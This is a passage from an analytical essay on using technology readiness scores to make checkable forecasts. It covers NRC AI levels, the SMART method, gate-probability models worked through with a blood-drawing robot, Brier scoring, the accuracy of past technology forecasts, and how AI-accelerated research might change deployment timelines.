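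The boundaries between levels could be hard to apply. Software that predicts when a backup cooling pump will fail might be Level 1 if the plant uses it to order spare parts, but it is surely Level 2 if the plant uses it to postpone an inspection. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and hasn't published a test of whether different reviewers would choose the same level.

The levels don't give a deployment date either. In 2023 the NRC expected that companies might apply to use AI "in the next few years". It has since looked for gaps in its rules, and one of its data scientists said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the rules were "fairly flexible". But Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC guidance implies that only certified professionals can carry out certain radiation safety tasks, so an AI system that could do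 the work would still need a certified professional.

By November 2026, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page listed three achievements: a steering committee, a workshop and a plan. It mentions no approval of AI to control a reactor. A September 2026 executive order told the agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for the same technologies, so the page's title doesn't signal a technical advance. Keyword counts used to track AI's progress will need to account for the new term.

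### SMART and the joint guidance

Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, designed a readiness method around the European Union's 2016 directive on network security. The directive required operators of essential services to take account of the "state of the art" in protecting their systems, but didn't define the term. *SMART* concludes that it means at least the best technique available to the operator. A good readiness score could therefore encourage adoption of a security tool by helping to show that operators should now have it. The EU replaced the directive in 2024, but the method could still work under the new one.

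SMART covers software in general. Assessors answer yes-or-no questions with evidence and place the software at one of six levels: idea, research, concept, trial, product or outdated. They also rate its security, risk, efficiency and scope for expansion as negative, neutral or positive. Each rating has several parts, and the lowest part sets the rating. Software can't reach the product level until all four ratings are positive.

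The "outdated" level improves on TRLs because it covers cases like SHA-1. The paper's example is ImageMagick, which began in 1987 as a tool for editing pictures on a single computer. Websites later used it to process files from strangers, and it had more than 600 reported vulnerabilities by the time the paper was written. Old industrial controllers face a similar danger when their owners connect them to AI systems over the internet.

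Under SMART, a widely used technology can fail to qualify as a "product". For example, hundreds of utilities might use an intrusion detector that protects them well but requires some trust in its maker's cloud service. If that trust makes its security rating neutral, the detector can't be a "product". This rule is reasonable advice for a cautious buyer but odd in a forecast of deployment, because people install plenty of software with mediocre security. Kumari and colleagues planned a trial but reported no results, and they didn't give the percentages that separate negative, neutral and positive ratings.

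The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and does not include a score. The agencies ask owners to understand AI's risks, decide whether they need it, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a way to fall back on older systems. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

The closest the guidance comes to a forecast is a fictional plan for a generator, in which an AI system should warn of failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. A real utility could check all of these targets if it added a deadline. The agencies report no test of whether owners who follow the guidance have fewer accidents or adopt AI sooner.

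### One score for a whole sector

An analyst who wanted a single readiness score for AI in electricity might rate demand forecasting 9, failure prediction 8 and unsupervised control of the grid 4, then average them to get 7. That average would make forecasting look unfinished decades after utilities began relying on it, and make control look nearly ready. Using the lowest score, 4, instead of the average would hide everything that utilities already use.

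Separate scores for advice and control would help, but they would need regular updates. A utility might use a program as an adviser for years and then let the same software act on its own recommendations. Its record as an adviser would contain little information about how often operators had quietly ignored it.

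## Turning a readiness score into a forecast that can be checked

A forecaster can use a readiness score to work out which steps a technology has completed and which it must still complete before people use it. For each remaining step, the forecaster estimates the chance that the technology will complete it and how long that will take, then combines these estimates into the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular date.

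### A worked example

The first step is to define the event. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many old predictions were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet made this true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to check.

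Suppose a company has built a robot that draws blood from hospital patients. A near-final prototype has worked on a real ward, which puts it at TRL 7. A checkable forecast would give the probability that at least 10% of American general hospitals will use such robots every working day by the end of 2035, about nine years from now. Three gates remain, with invented numbers:

| Gate | Chance of passing | Time if quick | Time if slow |
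|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the robot works in several hospitals without the maker's engineers | 0.8 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Approval: the regulator allows its sale | 0.6 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Purchasing: a tenth of hospitals buy it and use it daily | 0.5 | 3 years | 9 years |

The TRL mainly helps with the reliability gate. A robot at TRL 4 would have to pass extra gates first, but the approval and purchasing gates would be the same.

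The numbers in a real forecast should come from comparable cases, including failures. Drug phase success rates are calculated this way. The NASA transition times can be used to estimate how long a transition takes but not how likely it is, because every technology in those data succeeded. A few cases give only a rough estimate. If six of ten similar machines had won approval, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

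The chance of passing all three gates is:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

The average of the three chances is 0.63, which is higher than the chance of passing the approval gate or the purchasing gate, let alone all three. Adding an easy gate also raises the average, even though it lowers the chance of passing every gate. If hospitals' insurers must also agree to cover the robot, and there is a 95% chance that they will, the average rises to 0.71 while the chance of passing every gate falls to 0.23. A composite index that averages its ratings has this fault even if every rating is an accurate probability, so the problem is separate from that of averaging ordinal scores.

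The 24% has no deadline. If quick and slow are equally likely at each gate, there are eight equally likely totals: 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 years. Only three of the eight are within nine years, so the forecast for the end of 2035 is:

0.24 × 3/8 = 0.09

Moving the deadline to the end of 2038 includes two more totals and raises the forecast to 15%. A forecaster with good records would use the full range of past times instead of two per gate, usually by having a computer draw thousands of random combinations.

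### Gates that affect each other

Multiplying the chances of passing each gate is correct if the gates are independent or if each chance assumes that the technology has passed the earlier gates. Drug phase rates meet the second condition because analysts calculate the Phase 3 rate only from drugs that entered Phase 3. But if a forecaster asks three experts about three gates separately, their estimates may not meet it.

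In that case, the chance of passing all three gates could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It can't exceed 50%, the chance of passing the hardest gate. It could be zero because the chances of failure (20%, 40% and 50%) add up to 110%, which is enough for every possible outcome to include at least one failure.

A shared cause usually raises the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the robot turns out to be much gentler and more accurate than a nurse. If it does, its chances at the three gates are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. If it doesn't, they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, but the chance of passing all three is now:

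(0.72 + 0.036) / 2 = 0.38

Passing one gate can also make another harder to pass. The regulator might be more willing to approve the robot if a nurse stands beside it, but hospitals would then have less reason to buy it.

Delays can also share a cause. If a company is either fast at every gate or slow at every gate, the total is either 5 years or 16. The chance of success by 2035 then rises from 9% to 12%, and the chance by 2038 falls from 15% to 12%. This is an extreme case, since slow early steps didn't predict slow late ones in the NASA data.

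### The Brier score

One forecast of 9% can't be proved right or wrong, but a set of forecasts can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = Σ(forecast − outcome)² / number of forecasts

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives five technologies an 80% chance each of meeting their deadlines, and two of them do. The table compares that forecaster with one who said 40% every time:

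| Forecast | Two that happened | Three that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 each time | 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 | 3 × 0.8² = 1.92 | 2.00 / 5 = 0.40 |
| 0.4 each time | 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 | 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 | 1.20 / 5 = 0.24 |

Even forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, much better than 0.40. But five cases are too few to be sure that the first forecaster is overconfident. If all five chances really were 80% and the outcomes were independent, two or fewer successes would happen about 6% of the time.

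Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

The 40% baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses a rate that nobody knew until the outcomes were known. A fair baseline uses the rate from earlier cases. If that rate had been 30%, the baseline would have scored 0.25.

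To test a readiness score this way, a researcher could make two forecasts for each technology, one from the base rate alone and one from the base rate and the readiness score together. The readiness score is worth using only if adding it lowers the Brier score on cases that were not used to build the method.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) ran a similar test on electronic components. They tried to predict whether the best products on sale would improve by more than about 26% on a given measure in a given year. Their simpler model used four facts about past progress on that measure, and their larger one added 20 market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers. They fitted both models only to earlier years and then made 2,393 predictions covering 2005 to 2023.

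The simpler model had a Brier score of 0.0980 and the larger one 0.1048, so the extra indicators made the forecasts worse. When the larger model gave a chance of between 30% and 40%, improvements happened only 10% of the time. Improvements happened in about 11% of all cases. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and predicted it every time would have scored about 0.0975, slightly better than either model. All three scores are low mainly because improvements were rare, which is why Brier scores are only comparable on the same cases. The study is about technical performance, not deployment, but the dozens of ratings in a composite readiness index could easily make its forecasts worse in the same way.

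The choice of baseline can also change how good a forecast looks. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested software for picking medical research topics whose yearly number of papers would at least triple within about three years and reach 100. On past data, 85 of its 120 picks succeeded. That is about 47 times the 1.8 successes expected from random picks among all the topics tracked, but only about three times the 26.7 expected from random picks among the software's own shortlist.

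Gracia, whose company developed the software, already knew the outcomes of those tests. The stronger evidence will come from six sets of predictions that Gracia has sealed with digital fingerprints, so that nobody can alter them before they come due in 2029 and 2030. Gracia fixed in advance the date, the candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance. An agency that assigns TRLs could do the same. Gracia found no company or public programme that publishes whether its own past lists of emerging topics proved right.

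### How past technology forecasts did

Several researchers have graded old technology forecasts. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's famous 1967 list. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked for features that accurate forecasts had in common. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded predictions about warfare in 2020 and summarised earlier work, including a study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente.

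| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 predictions from 1981 for 2011 | The event happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a predicted year | The event fell within 30% of the forecast horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
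| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | The technology was at TRL 8, on sale or in at least experimental use | 76% |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes at least partly from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted robot scouts for 2020 and the first one appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the robot appeared 12 years early and their rule allowed an error of only about seven. The stricter rule suits a planner who needs a date, while the looser one may be enough for someone choosing which research to fund.

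Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade the forecasts, and collected 637 assessments. They deliberately left out how widely armies had adopted each technology, because that depends on politics and war as well as engineering. Their 76% success rate therefore covers whether a technology worked, at or slightly before first operational use, and not how widely it spread. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction. They didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they recognise as a serious gap.

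The only test of diffusion they describe comes from TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. TechCast reported an average error of +3 to −1 years at a ten-year horizon. The project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, which would make this accuracy less impressive.

Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, even though the 30% rule allowed an error of only seven months either way for a two-year forecast, compared with six years for a 20-year one. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when an event would happen. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events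 that happened at all. For a gate model, this suggests asking experts about the chances of passing and using past records to estimate the times.

The evidence for that advice isn't strong. The forecasters weren't all answering the same questions, so those who extended trends may have worked on easier ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes two rounds of the work, which began as a Pentagon project. The first round checked 310 forecasts and the second 1,055. In the second, six of eight methods beat a random guess. But Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the 2013 paper's model of random guessing. He also thinks it is hard to learn much from any of these studies, because the forecasters rarely gave probabilities and there was usually no baseline.

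Kott and Perconti's list shows why a baseline matters. One forecaster predicted that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons by 2020, while two others predicted that a laser on an aircraft would be able to destroy another aircraft. They couldn't all be right. Without a baseline, it's hard to say how much skill an average of 76% required. The mental health study comes closer to having a baseline, because half of its 18 predictions were that something would not happen. Someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right only about 5% of the time.

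Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for physical ones, such as vehicles and guns. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but couldn't explain why. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did well because steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967.

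Fye and colleagues found that forecast events were about as likely to come early as late, so there is no general correction to apply. Nearly all the companies that promised driverless cars in the 2010s gave dates that were too early. Forecasters of AI's abilities have recently made the opposite mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) both underestimated progress. The AI experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

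### If AI speeds up research

A gate model takes its probabilities and time lags from technologies developed by human researchers. If AI takes over much of the research, new technologies may arrive sooner than the model predicts. This is a serious objection to the whole method, and the evidence for it grew stronger in 2026.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

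Their main evidence is a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

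Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends. Most of these simple projections put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and most don't account for AI speeding up progress further.

The agreement between the projections is less reassuring because several rely on data from the same company. The 80% is an acknowledged guess, and METR removed from the public version the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the speed-up. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. Most of the tests also had clear goals and answers that a computer could check, unlike much of the work of deploying a technology.

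The group has overestimated the pace of AI progress and, more recently, underestimated it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. These errors are a good reason to keep the ranges wide, but few forecasters grade their own work in public at all.

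Patel (2026), in the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, presents a slower view. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep producing better AI with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI does all the research. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that such a loop would continue for long, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast has also moved to an earlier date, since a previous interview by Patel had a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

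The two could eventually be compared by Brier score, where lower is better. If Kokotajlo's chance is 60% and Erdil's is 20%, and AI surpasses every expert before 2029, Kokotajlo scores 0.16 and Erdil scores 0.64. If it doesn't, Kokotajlo scores 0.36 and Erdil scores 0.04. One question won't show who is the better forecaster, but Erdil has also made predictions for 2027, including that AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

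### What faster research would leave unchanged

Lifland and colleagues could be right about AI research but wrong about the blood-drawing robot, because an AI company can test a new training method as soon as it has the chips, while the robot's maker has to wait for patients, officials and hospital managers.

| Gate | What faster research could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
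| Engineering | Design, software and simulated tests | Building machines and running them long enough to find rare faults |
| Clinical trials | Choosing a treatment, planning the trial and analysing results | Enrolling patients and following them |
| Construction | Design and paperwork | Site work, deliveries and connection to the grid |
| Approval | Preparing the application and checking it for gaps | Hearings, legal deadlines and officials' decisions |
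| Adoption | Improving the product and lowering its cost | Budgets, staff training and replacing old equipment |

Part of the remaining time can be calculated. To show with 95% confidence that the robot seriously injures fewer than one patient in 10,000, its maker needs about 30,000 blood draws without a serious injury. Five robots that each draw blood 50 times a day would take 120 days, and 20 would take 30. A better design wouldn't reduce the number of draws needed.

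Other waits depend on rules that people could change. Instead of waiting for a year-long drug trial to finish, a regulator could decide to accept an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, as evidence that the drug works. AI could help find such signs and show that they are reliable. Regulators could also use AI to read applications, but how quickly they would trust it depends on institutions rather than on the speed of research.

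In the robot example, the average time to pass all three gates is 10.5 years, including two years of reliability engineering. If AI made that engineering ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the average would fall by about a sixth, to 8.7 years, and even if the engineering were instant, it would still be 8.5 years.

Fast AI progress might raise the robot's chance of being deployed more than it speeds up deployment. Suppose it makes the robot certain to become reliable and raises its chance of approval from 60% to 80%, while its chance at the purchasing gate stays at 50%. The chance of passing all three gates then rises from 24% to 40%. With engineering ten times faster, half of the possible total times are within nine years, so the forecast for 2035 is half of 40%, or 20%, compared with 9% without fast AI progress.

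A forecaster who is unsure whether AI progress will be fast can average the two forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its scenario. Erdil's 20% chance of fast progress gives a forecast of 11%, and the 60% used above for Kokotajlo gives 16%. Their large disagreement about AI therefore changes this forecast by only 5 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the speed-up starts at once, which probably overstates its effect.

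The result changes if fast AI progress also shortens the later gates. If approval and purchasing always took their quick times in that world, the robot would need only a little over four years, and the two forecasts would be 15% and 28%. Someone who expects AI to surpass every expert could reasonably argue for this assumption, since such an AI might produce a robot so good and cheap that regulators and hospitals would hurry.

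Forecasters can check before 2035 whether AI is shortening the later gates, because many of the times for reviews, trials and building projects are already on record. If it is, those times should start to fall. In drug development they hadn't by 2025, when enrolment took longer and the gaps between trials grew.
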